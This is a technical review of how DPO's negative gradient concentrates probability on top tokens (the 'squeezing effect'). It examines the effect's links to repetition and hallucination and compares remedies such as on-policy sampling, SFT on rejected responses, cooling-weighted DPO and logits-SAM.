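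The squeezing account predicts this, but longer SFT changes several things at once. Ten epochs make the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, but they also make the chosen responses much more likely before DPO begins. Once the model has partly memorised the chosen responses, their probability has further to fall. Longer SFT also brings the reference model closer to the chosen responses, which is when Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues expect their probability to fall.

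After more SFT, the probabilities of unrelated sentences and scrambled words fell faster, even though the model had never trained on those responses. Greater concentration can explain this, but memorisation can't. To test the two causes separately, one could make the model more peaked without extra training, for example by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1, and then run the same DPO stage from both the original and the modified model.

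The experiment also differs somewhat from practice because it uses the same learning rate for SFT and DPO. Ren and Sutherland note that developers usually choose a lower rate for DPO, which weakens the squeezing.

### Later and larger runs

The models in these experiments are small and old by 2026 standards, and the largest has 2.8 billion parameters. Mouiche and Bahi repeated the DPO measurements on four models, two of them with 7 billion parameters. They trained for five or six epochs at the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and measured the change in log-probability since the end of SFT. The table gives their results for three of these models on Anthropic-HH.

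| Model | Change in chosen responses | Change in rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 |

The Pythia run reproduces the original pattern. The argmax log-likelihood rose, while the log-likelihoods of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fell. The log-likelihood of the unrelated responses fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the rejected responses, which DPO was penalising. An explanation based on the similarity between the two responses in a pair would not predict this. The totals again depend on response length, so the comparison with the rejected responses is only rough.

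However, the argmax gain was much smaller than in the original, at 5.85 against 50. The shorter training explains at most some of the difference. Ren and Sutherland also took their probing prompts from the training set, whereas Mouiche and Bahi evaluated on held-out data. Perhaps a large part of the original rise was specific to contexts the model had seen many times. Testing one model on both kinds of prompt would settle this.

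The decline also occurs in Qwen1.5-7B, so it isn't confined to very small models. Qwen's chosen responses fell about half as much as Pythia's, but its rejected responses also fell less. The fall in the chosen responses was 60 per cent of the fall in the rejected ones for Qwen, compared with 45 per cent for Pythia.

LLaMA-7B hardly changed on Anthropic-HH, and on UltraFeedback its chosen responses became more likely by 1.13. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone doesn't determine squeezing. The Anthropic-HH result is weak evidence about squeezing either way, because the run made the rejected responses less likely by under one unit and so barely applied a negative gradient. The UltraFeedback result matches an earlier experiment by Tajwar and colleagues, in which Mistral 7B's chosen responses became more likely on the same dataset. DPO therefore often makes chosen responses less likely,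 but not always, even with off-policy data.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* uses a much larger model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that takes both images and text. The paper attributes the instability of ordinary DPO to squeezing by easy or unsuitable negative examples. Its main comparison reports test scores, averaged over five runs, rather than the probabilities of top tokens. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, DPO scored higher than SFT on Flickr30k (86.5 against 83.2) but lower on NoCaps (118.9 against 120.4). DPO also did worse than SFT on the general test MMBench, where its 84.9 was no better than the score before any fine-tuning. Squeezing could explain these mixed results, but so could many other problems.

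Squeezing can also coexist with a useful negative gradient. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the positive and negative halves of off-policy DPO separately. The positive half did most to move the model towards targets similar to the training data, while the negative half had a clear effect only on targets outside that distribution, and only later in training. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. Its ablations removed the negative half early in training or the positive half later on, and each half appeared to remain useful even when it was working against a target outside the training distribution. So a measured drop in the probability of chosen or unrelated responses doesn't by itself show that the model would have done better without the penalties.

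None of these DPO runs isolates the effect of off-policy responses, because none compares them with on-policy responses while keeping everything else equal. Ren and Sutherland ran no on-policy version, explaining that on-policy responses change as the model trains, which makes them hard to track with a probing dataset prepared in advance. One could avoid this difficulty with a simpler control that samples two responses to each of the 5,000 prompts from the model after SFT, has a judge rank them, and runs ordinary DPO on these fixed pairs while tracking the same 14 kinds of response.

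If the off-policy argument is correct, the argmax log-likelihood should rise more slowly in that run, at least until the model has moved away from its own earlier samples. The pairs would have to match the original ones in length and in how similar their two responses are, because Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests that this similarity can matter more than where the responses came from.

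## Repetition and hallucination after fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland propose explanations for two faults in some fine-tuned models, which repeat the same phrases or answer one question with material that belongs to another. The paper's abstract lists both faults as kinds of hallucination, but the explanations have little in common. They attribute repetition to the squeezing effect, which requires a negative gradient like the one in DPO, while their explanation for the borrowed material concerns SFT and doesn't require a negative gradient.

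### From likelier top tokens to repeated phrases

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods (rules for choosing the next token). They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.22 per cent when the model sampled from its full distribution and 0.28 per cent for human text.

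They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, even randomly chosen ones, so a loop tends to sustain itself once started.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that DPO makes the model's predictions more peaked, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding and falls into loops more easily. They say only that this "could be a reasonable explanation", and the evidence varies across the steps of the argument.

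| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| DPO makes top tokens likelier in the contexts of the chosen responses | Measured, as the rise in argmax log-likelihood from −113 to −63 |
| The same happens in the contexts the model reaches when it writes by itself | Not measured, though the rise after scrambled text makes it plausible |
| The model follows its top tokens for longer stretches | Follows from the previous step |
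| Those stretches lead into a repeated phrase | Measured for greedy decoding in GPT-2 Large, not in a model trained with DPO |
| Each repetition makes the next one likelier | Measured in the same study of GPT-2 Large |
| The model repeats itself more after DPO than before | No rates reported |

The third step can have a large effect. If the typical top token's probability rises from 0.32 to 0.53, as in the earlier estimate for 100-token responses, the chance of sampling the top token ten times in a row increases from about 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 550.

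Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect without any training. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and values below 1 make the distribution more peaked. In the colour example, three penalties on "beige" raised "blue" from 0.90 to 0.994. Sampling from the original distribution at a temperature of 0.5 also gives "blue" 0.994, and "green" ends at 0.004 in both cases. Holtzman and colleagues found that, with the choice limited to the 40 most likely tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the share of repetitive passages from 0.78 to 8.86 per cent. This is good evidence that more peaked predictions can cause loops, at least in GPT-2 Large.

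But peaked predictions don't always lead to loops. A model reciting the alphabet is almost certain of every letter and repeats nothing. Squeezing favours whichever token is already likeliest, so it causes a loop only if the likeliest tokens lead back to words the model has just written. If the likeliest token ends the response, squeezing makes a loop less likely. Ren writes that squeezing drives probability towards high-frequency tokens, but the formulas contain only a token's probability in its context, which can be high even for a rare word.

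### The example outputs

Ren and Sutherland show two degenerate outputs. The first is a farewell that repeatedly thanks the user for "using me" and invites further requests. The second begins with sensible advice on exercising the calf muscles, then becomes a long series of questions that start with "What if it makes you" and are either identical or differ mainly in the last word.

These outputs accompany a test of a modified pipeline, in which SFT trains on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland say that both pipelines inevitably produced degenerate responses but that these were "less common" with the modified one, though they give no count. Ren is more cautious in the thesis, writing that the change mitigates the problem "to some extent", based on a check of some validation prompts.

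A count of degenerate answers may well have existed. The test used 1,000 questions, and the comparison left out degenerate answers, which made the number of compared examples "slightly smaller than 1000". Degenerate answers were therefore a small minority. Reporting how many each model produced, including before DPO, would have tested the last step in the table.

The remark fits the squeezing account, because the modified pipeline also ended with a lower argmax log-likelihood. However, that pipeline trained on twice as many responses during SFT, and the extra variety could have reduced repetition in some other way. Both pipelines used the same sampling settings, so decoding can't explain a difference between them, although it could explain why either model repeated itself at all.

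### Repetition without a negative gradient

Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large often fell into loops under greedy decoding. Ren and Sutherland's introduction cites their work for repetition "after preference tuning", but GPT-2 Large had no preference training, so a model can repeat itself without ever being penalised for a rejected response.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that the standard training objective, maximising the likelihood of human text, leaves a model with too much probability on repeats and frequent words. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text is much less probable per token than text produced by searching for likely sequences, and suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

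Welleck and colleagues' remedy, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of unwanted tokens such as repeats. It made the model's text less repetitive, and the model still predicted human text about as well. Lowering the probability of tokens can therefore reduce repetition, though it may also cause it.

Newer models can also repeat themselves before preference training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that had received no post-training (neither SFT nor preference training). The model repeated at least one eight-token sequence in 46 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent for a commercial model on the same questions. A high rate of repetition after DPO is therefore weak evidence about DPO's effect unless we also know the rate before it.

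### Measurements before and after DPO

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) contains such a comparison. It trains a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal activations a language model produces when processing it. After SFT, the model generates eight reconstructions of each text. A reward scores how well each one preserves the text's meaning, details, names and numbers, and the reconstructions are ranked by score to form pairs for DPO.

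In Qwen3-4B, one round of DPO with the standard reward raised the rate of repetition within outputs from 0.8 to 4.6 per cent. Repetition also increased with each of the six other versions of the reward tested, to between 1.2 and 7.4 per cent. After SFT on only the chosen responses from the standard pairs, the rate was 0.6 per cent, so exposure to those responses can't explain the rise. The most obvious remaining difference is DPO's negative gradient on the rejected responses.

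This is the best evidence here that a negative gradient can increase repetition, but it doesn't show that squeezing is responsible. The model wrote the rejected responses itself just before each round, so most of their tokens should have been fairly likely, and the squeeze should have been weak at first. The squeeze could have grown as the model moved away from its samples, since the learning rate was 20 times the one Ren and Sutherland used. The reward is another possible cause, because it is higher for text from which a second model can answer questions and includes no penalty for repetition. Measuring the probabilities of top tokens before and after DPO would help separate these explanations.

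Repetition kept growing over further rounds of DPO, and the reconstructions also became longer. Ren and Sutherland had warned that squeezing could do more harm in iterative DPO, where each round trains on the previous model's output and can amplify its existing biases. The growth fits that warning, but longer outputs also leave more room for repetition.

DPO can also remove repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) applied it to three recurring failures in a deployed system, using training data in which text repeated two, four, eight or sixteen times. The repetition rate fell to zero from 13–30 per cent for the first failure, from 60 to 2 per cent for the second, and from 45 per cent to zero for the third. Each test had only 25 to 30 cases, but the reductions are too large to be due to chance.

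The squeezing effect is consistent with this result. Once a phrase has repeated several times, its next token is usually the most likely one, so penalising it should make other tokens more likely, just as penalising "blue" made every other colour more likely. Whether DPO causes or reduces repetition may therefore depend on whether the rejected responses contain loops or just wording that is unlikely under the model.

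In a small run in *One Byte, One Token*, repetition instead increased after DPO on 218 pairs in which the rejected answers were repetitive. But the model ranked the pairs correctly only 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The training failed to teach the model to prefer the non-repetitive answers, so the run is weak evidence about the side effects of a successful penalty.

### Borrowed answers after supervised fine-tuning

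The explanation of hallucination starts from a measurement Ren and Sutherland made during SFT. They tracked the probability that the model would answer one training prompt, A, with the chosen response to an unrelated training prompt, B. That response does not answer A, but its log-probability still rose throughout training, although more slowly than that of A's own response.

They attribute the rise both to learning A's answer, which B's answer resembles, and to learning B's answer directly under prompt B. Ren adds that the second effect should be stronger when the prompts are about similar topics.

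The test-set answers serve as a control because they had much the same style as B's answer, but the model never trained on them. Their style alone raised their probability early in SFT, and it then fell. The probability of B's answer therefore seems to have kept rising because the model trained on that answer, not just because of its style.

Ren and Sutherland conjecture that a model asked question A might give an answer "from (or partially from)" question B, an explanation Ren's thesis calls hypothetical. They measured the probability of texts they supplied and didn't check whether the model's own answers contained facts from other questions.

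The probabilities of complete borrowed answers were also tiny. In the plots for Anthropic-HH, their average log-probability stays below −120, or less than one chance in $10^{52}$. Some short answers will be more likely than average, but a model would almost never reproduce a typical one in full. If the mechanism matters in practice, it must be because models reuse phrases or single facts from these answers.

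A rise in the total log-probability doesn't show that the model is more likely to start using such a phrase. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of B's answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens, and SFT leaves the first five at a log-probability of −3 each but raises the other 45 from −2 to −1. The total rises from −105 to −60 because the model is more likely to finish the answer once given those five tokens, even though it is no more likely to begin it.

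This pattern is plausible because the contexts become more alike as the answer proceeds. At the first token, the context is only prompt A or prompt B. By the fortieth, it also includes 39 identical response tokens, so learning under one prompt probably transfers more strongly to the other. Plotting the change at each position would show whether SFT makes the model more likely to start an answer learned from another prompt or only to complete one.

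Squeezing appears to make a model less likely to reuse answers it learned for other prompts. When Ren and Sutherland continued training with DPO, all the responses in their plots became less likely, including the chosen responses to other prompts. Their measurements therefore conflict with the idea that squeezing causes both repetition and hallucination, at least for complete answers.

### The "fscore" example

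Ren illustrates the idea with an example from Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who sort hallucinations by their causes. One of their categories covers errors already in the pretraining data and facts that a model takes out of context. In the example, a user asks for a Python function that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model writes code that imports a function called `fscore` from `sklearn.metrics`, which has no function of that name.

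Ren suggests that the name came from tutorials or forum posts where people wrote "fscore" informally. That wording makes sense in a conversation but breaks a program. If so, the model reused a phrase from one context in another where it doesn't belong, much as it might answer question A with part of the answer to question B.

This example is an analogy to the SFT result, not a test of it, because the supposed source is pretraining data, whereas the measured curve concerns 5,000 fine-tuning examples. It also doesn't establish where the name `fscore` came from. A model could have assembled it from correct code without copying a forum post, since scikit-learn has functions called `f1_score` and `precision_recall_fscore_support`.

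Ren suggests that more explicit prompts might help, for instance by making clear that the user wants executable code rather than casual discussion. He draws no firm conclusion about remedies and limits his explanation to this one kind of hallucination.

### Gaps in knowledge and other causes of factual error

A different explanation is that SFT trains a model to state facts it doesn't know. If the training answers often contain unfamiliar facts, the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) addresses this possibility. Ren and Sutherland cite that paper only as an earlier observation that SFT introduces hallucinations, and they don't test their own explanation against this one.

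The two explanations predict different errors. If the model reuses answers from its training data, its false statements should often match particular training responses, especially responses to similar prompts. If fine-tuning has trained it to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, the false statements need not appear in the training data, and removing unfamiliar facts from that data should reduce them. One could fine-tune one copy of a model on familiar facts and another on unfamiliar facts, then search both copies' errors for matches with the training responses. Both causes could operate together, since a model that lacks the right fact may be more likely to reuse one from a similar question.

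*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also reports factual errors before and after DPO, though again only for reconstructing text. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, four rounds of DPO raised the rate of invented names from 6 to 10 per cent. The share of ages correct to within two years fell from 49 to 27 per cent, and accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 per cent, no better than the score without any reconstructed text. But the score for recovering the patient's main complaint rose from 38 to 51 per cent.

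The paper suggests that this trade-off arose because the reward seldom depended on age or sex. This explanation doesn't require squeezing or borrowed answers, and the results don't show whether the invented names came from the training texts. However, repetition and factual failure did occur together in one setting, where Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed Wikipedia passages from its own final layer. DPO lowered the score for details there because degenerate outputs had lost the facts needed to answer the questions.

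## On-policy sampling and other ways to avoid penalising unlikely tokens

If squeezing comes from penalising low-probability tokens, developers can reduce it by penalising likelier ones instead. Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy DPO already does this, because a response sampled from the model consists mostly of tokens with fairly high probability. Other methods keep the off-policy responses but either make them likelier before DPO starts or weaken the penalty on them.

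### Penalising what the model writes

In the colour example, penalising "blue" spreads some of its probability over the other words. Penalising "beige" can remove at most one answer in a hundred, and it also makes "green" and "red" less likely.

With on-policy sampling, training penalises "beige" only as often as the model produces it. Suppose training penalises 100 random samples: 90 of "blue", six of "green", three of "red" and one of "beige". Each penalty on "blue" lowers its logit by $0.10s$, and each penalty on another word raises it by $0.90s$. The falls and rises each total $9s$, so the logit of "blue" doesn't change, as the $p - q$ formula predicts when rejected tokens match the model's own distribution. If a dataset's rejected responses contained "beige" ten times as often, the extra penalties would raise the logit of "blue" with nothing to offset them.

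This balance holds only if the rejected responses are random samples. In practice a judge selects them, and its method affects how unlikely they are.

### The online loop and its cost

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form of online DPO. At each step, the current model writes $K$ responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The model is updated once on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss, and the updated model writes new responses for the next step.

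Using the worst of $K$ sampled responses as the rejected one can reintroduce unlikely tokens into the rejected responses. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's responses contain "beige", and the judge always ranks those last. The rejected response then contains "beige" about 2 per cent of the time with two samples, 8 per cent with eight and 47 per cent with 64. A larger $K$ makes the contrast within each pair clearer, but it also makes the rejected responses less typical of the model. On-policy pairs should therefore cause less squeezing when $K$ is small or when the judge's rankings depend little on how rare a response is.

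The loop also takes more computation than ordinary DPO, which starts with finished pairs. An online run has to sample every response one token at a time. With 5,000 prompts, eight samples each and four epochs, the model would have to write 160,000 responses and the judge would have to score them all. Ren points out that this brings back the need for a reward model or other verifier, which DPO was designed to avoid. Online DPO is still simpler than PPO, which also trains a second network to predict future rewards.

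*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses less compute by generating a batch of on-policy pairs once, before DPO training begins or resumes, so the judge doesn't have to run inside the training loop. Developers can then mix these pairs with existing off-policy data. Two samples for each of the 5,000 prompts above would mean only 10,000 responses. But the pairs go out of date as the model changes, so if squeezing is the main problem with off-policy data, this version should perform as well as the full loop at first and worse later.

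### Comparisons of online and offline training

The main early evidence comes from two 2024 papers, which Ren and Sutherland cite for the claim that on-policy methods often do better than off-policy ones. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge during training. Tajwar and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods with and without fresh samples. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) more cautiously says that online learning "may often produce better results", and argues that offline methods are still worth improving.

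The more recent *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* tested OPA-DPO, a 2025 variant of DPO that emphasises on-policy data, on a 72-billion-parameter model. OPA-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on every test. On CIDEr, the captioning score, it led by 138.5 to 136.9 on COCO, 121.3 to 118.9 on NoCaps and 86.7 to 86.5 on Flickr30k. On MMBench it led by 87.2 to 84.9. PPO, which also trains on the model's own samples, did better than DPO on COCO and worse on Flickr30k.

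These figures suggest a modest advantage for on-policy data, but they come from comparisons of complete training recipes. Even a comparison that changed only the source of the responses wouldn't show that squeezing caused the difference, because fresh samples differ from old ones in other ways too.

One alternative explanation is coverage, or how well the data represents the responses that the best achievable model would give. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the error of offline methods shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is larger when coverage is worse. Halving the error takes four times as much data. An on-policy learner can do better, because after roughly $C$ comparisons it has learned enough to sample better responses. The next batch has better coverage, which improves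 the batch after that. The paper argues that existing on-policy methods already benefit from this, without any special technique for exploring new responses.

The coverage argument doesn't depend on how the softmax redistributes probability, so on-policy DPO could have an advantage even if negative gradients caused no squeezing. The simpler explanation, that training should use text like what the model currently writes, doesn't depend on squeezing either. Ren and Sutherland accept that on-policy sampling probably helps for several reasons.

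Mixing the sources within each pair would help separate these explanations. One run could use chosen responses from a dataset and rejected responses from the model, and another could do the opposite. The squeezing account predicts that the source of the rejected response matters most, with the argmax log-likelihood rising faster when that response comes from the dataset. In the coverage account, the rejected response's probability has no special role. The pairs in the two runs would again need to match in length and in how similar their two responses are.

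### SFT on both responses

Ren and Sutherland tried to isolate squeezing in a different way. They kept the off-policy pairs and the DPO stage unchanged, but also trained on the rejected responses during SFT so that these would be more likely when DPO began. Ren describes this as making the rejected responses more on-policy without any sampling or judging.

Training a model on both the chosen and rejected responses with SFT, before penalising the rejected one, can reduce the squeezing effect. Suppose the chosen response says "blue" and the rejected one says "beige", and that SFT on both leaves "blue" at 0.50, "beige" at 0.40, "green" at 0.06 and "red" at 0.04. A penalty on "beige" with $s = 1$ then lowers the probability of "green" by about 8 per cent. In the original distribution, where "beige" started at 0.01, the same penalty cut it by more than half.

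The main test used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. Ren and Sutherland trained two copies of the model with two epochs of SFT, one on only the chosen responses and the other on both the chosen and rejected responses. They then gave both copies the same DPO training on the same pairs. They sampled answers to 1,000 test questions from each model and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku which answer was more helpful. The table shows how often the judges preferred the modified pipeline, which used both kinds of response in SFT.

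| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

Before DPO, the model that had learned the rejected responses was slightly worse, as expected. After four epochs of DPO, both judges rated it better. With about 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Claude's win rate of 0.515 after two epochs is therefore compatible with no difference, but both judges' win rates after four epochs are well beyond what chance would explain.

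The probabilities also changed as the squeezing account predicts. SFT raised the probabilities of the chosen responses almost equally in the two pipelines, so the modified pipeline's advantage didn't come from learning them better. During DPO, the log-probabilities of every tracked kind of response fell more slowly in the modified pipeline. Its argmax log-likelihood was higher than the baseline's after SFT, but dropped sharply when DPO began and ended lower. The drop resembles the effect of penalising "blue", because SFT had turned many rejected tokens into top tokens. The curves on UltraFeedback were broadly similar, except that the argmax log-likelihood rose slowly at the start of DPO instead of dropping.

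The design rules out some explanations that apply to on-policy sampling. Both DPO runs used the same pairs, so the modified pipeline had no fresher responses or better coverage at that stage. However, its SFT stage used twice as many responses and twice as many updates, which alone could have improved its answers after DPO. A fairer baseline would add 5,000 responses to other prompts to the SFT data, matching the amount of training without directly raising the probability of the rejected responses that DPO later penalises.

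The GPT-3.5 win rates are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT-3.5 preferred four epochs of DPO to none 67 per cent of the time in the baseline pipeline and 69 per cent in the modified one, so DPO helped both by about the same amount. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO assumes, those two figures and the modified pipeline's win rate of 0.473 before DPO imply a final win rate of about 0.49, but the direct comparison gave 0.693. The same calculation for Claude gives 0.57, reasonably close to its direct figure of 0.605, so Claude's smaller estimate is safer to use.

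Leaving out degenerate answers probably worked against the modified pipeline, because it produced fewer of them and a judge would normally have counted an endless repetition as a loss.

The modified model's advantage over the baseline shrank between four and six epochs, and with Claude as judge the change is larger than chance would easily explain. If squeezing kept building up in the baseline, the advantage should have grown. Perhaps the modified model had begun to degrade too, since both judges preferred its answers after four epochs to those after six.

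Ren and Sutherland say there is no need to worry about the model overfitting to the rejected responses during SFT, because DPO pushes harder when a model separates the chosen and rejected responses poorly. But DPO measures separation relative to the model after SFT, so the push starts at the same strength in both pipelines, however likely SFT has made the rejected response. If SFT left the rejected response far more likely than the chosen one, DPO could reach a large margin and almost stop pushing while the rejected response was still more likely.

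Ren considers the method generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one. If the rejected response contains harmful material, SFT would teach the model to produce it, and DPO might not fully undo this. In that case, he suggests running SFT on a range of acceptable alternatives, so that the rejected response falls in a flatter part of the distribution without being trained on directly.

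### Limits on the penalty

A developer can also leave both the responses and the SFT stage alone and change the loss. Ren and Sutherland note that several variants of DPO restrict the negative gradient, often without aiming to prevent squeezing. One of these is SPPO, whose loss for a pair is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{c}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{c}{2}\right)^2$$

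where $c$ is a constant. The second term pushes the rejected response down until its log-probability is $c/2$ below its starting value. If the response falls further, the same term pushes it back up. DPO sets no such limit on either response.

SPPO's limit depends on how far the response has fallen, not on how likely it is. A rejected response that was very unlikely at the start still gets the full penalty at first. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* instead bases the strength of the penalty on the response's current probability. Its method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, multiplies the rejected response's term by

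$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability of the rejected response's tokens, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which the response counts as too easy to reject, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 0.5$, a response that averages −2 per token gets a weight of 0.88, and one that averages −4 gets 0.12. The new loss is

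$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+ - w\,\Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model.

Because the weight makes the negative gradient weaker than the positive one, the positive gradient more than cancels the squeezing in a context that both responses share. Suppose the chosen word is "green", the rejected word is "beige" and $w$ is 0.1. One step with $s = 1$ in the original colour example lowers "blue" from 0.90 to 0.68 and raises "green" to 0.26. It also raises "beige" from 0.010 to 0.015. If the whole rejected response becomes likelier, its weight rises and the penalty strengthens again.

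However, the weight also appears inside the margin, which partly undoes its effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected one's has fallen by 50. In ordinary DPO the margin is 5, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ reduces the penalty to $0.0067\beta$. With $w = 0.1$, the margin is only 0.5 and the factor is 0.38. Multiplying by $w$ gives a penalty of $0.038\beta$, nearly six times as strong as in ordinary DPO. Here $w$ has to fall below about 0.014 before the penalty is weaker than in DPO. The method reliably changes the balance between the two gradients, but it doesn't always make the negative one smaller.

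The weight also uses an average over the whole response. The earlier example response, with 90 tokens at probability 0.8 and ten at 0.01, has a geometric mean of 0.52, so it would usually keep nearly its full penalty, even on the ten unlikely tokens. A weight for each token would match the theory better.

### Results for the cooling weight

The paper trained two copies of the same SFT model on 10,000 simple captioning examples, one with DPO and one with the new loss, and compared their token distributions on 1,000 other examples. Under DPO, the top token often ended with more than 80 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 per cent under the new loss. The total variation distance from the starting distribution, which measures how much probability moved between tokens, was about 0.45 for DPO and 0.15 for the new loss. DPO also made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

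This fits the squeezing account, but any weaker training signal would also keep a model closer to its starting point. To test whether the cooling weight produces less concentration for a given amount of change, one could compare it with an ordinary DPO run stopped once the distribution had moved by the same 0.15.

The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr for COCO, against 136.9 for DPO. But most of its gain over ordinary SFT came from the first of its two stages, which is a modified form of SFT. The table shows the results of removing one part at a time.

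| Version | CIDEr on COCO | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 89.6 |
| Fixed weight instead of the cooling weight | 141.5 | 88.3 |
| No preference training | 140.7 | 86.7 |
| No modified SFT | 137.6 | 86.3 |
| Very easy rejected responses included | 137.4 | 87.4 |

Replacing the cooling weight with a fixed number lowered CIDEr by only 1.1 points, although the abstract calls the weight the "primary driver" of the gains. Removing the modified SFT lowered it by 5.0 points, and including very easy rejected responses lowered it by 5.2. On COCO, including those responses left the model worse off than no preference training at all, which supports the basic idea. It also suggests that the weight doesn't neutralise easy responses by itself, since if it did, filtering them out would have made little difference.

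The modified SFT stage works differently from its description. Besides the usual loss on the chosen response, it adds a term proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; C + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $C$ is a set threshold. The paper says this stops the model from making the negative response too unlikely. But the term is zero when that response is unlikely, and when the response is likely, minimising the term lowers its probability. So the formula as printed applies a negative gradient only to likely responses and switches it off before they become unlikely. That should squeeze very little, although it is the opposite of what Ren and Sutherland did in their SFT stage.

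In a separate test, the modified SFT kept the entropy of the model's predictions higher than ordinary SFT did. The paper counts the falling entropy under ordinary SFT as squeezing, although ordinary SFT has no negative gradient.

The results also provide little evidence about on-policy sampling. The abstract emphasises on-policy negatives, but in the main experiment GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by making small changes to the chosen ones. The two captions in each pair therefore share most of their words, so their gradients probably cancel each other more than in ordinary preference pairs.

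### Sharpness-aware minimisation in logit space

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters. SAM is usually used to find parameters where small changes barely raise the loss. The paper's version, logits-SAM, moves only the output matrix in the first step, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the training time, whereas ordinary SAM nearly doubles it.

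For a negative gradient, the direction that increases the loss is the one that makes the penalised token likelier and the top token less likely. SAM therefore calculates the penalty as if the distribution were a little less peaked. In the single-context setting, with small steps, the change in the logits becomes

$$\Delta z = s\,\big[(p - e_y) - r\,H\,(p - e_y)\big]$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the softmax derivatives given earlier, and $r$ is $\rho$ times the length of $h$ divided by the length of $p - e_y$. The product $H(p - e_y)$ is the change in probabilities that the ordinary penalty would cause, per unit of $s$. So the correction lowers the logits of tokens that were about to gain probability and raises those of tokens that were about to lose it.

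In the colour example, a penalty on "beige" with $r = 1$ raises "blue" to 0.952 with the correction, compared with 0.957 without it, and "green" ends at 0.031 instead of 0.028. The correction therefore reduces the squeezing but doesn't prevent it. The correction also gets weaker as the distribution becomes more peaked, because there is less probability left to move and $H(p - e_y)$ shrinks.

Real values of $r$ may be much smaller than 1. The first step can't move any logit by more than $\rho$ times the length of $h$. The paper's hyperparameter search covered values of $\rho$ between 0.00001 and 0.001. If $\rho$ is 0.0001 and $h$ has a length of 100, no logit can move by more than 0.01. A correction that small would have to build up over many updates to matter.

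The paper's measurements agree with the theory in direction. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM made the chosen responses more likely than ordinary training did, slowed the fall in the rejected responses' probability, and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. It also improved DPO's results on every benchmark the paper used. The table gives win rates in per cent. GPT-5-mini judged the responses for Pythia-2.8B, and versions of GPT-4 judged those for Mistral-7B.

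| Model and comparison | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Anthropic-HH, against the SFT model | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Pythia, Anthropic-HH, against the chosen responses | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Pythia, Reddit summaries, against the SFT model | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Pythia, Reddit summaries, against the chosen responses | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 with length control | 13.1 | 13.9 |
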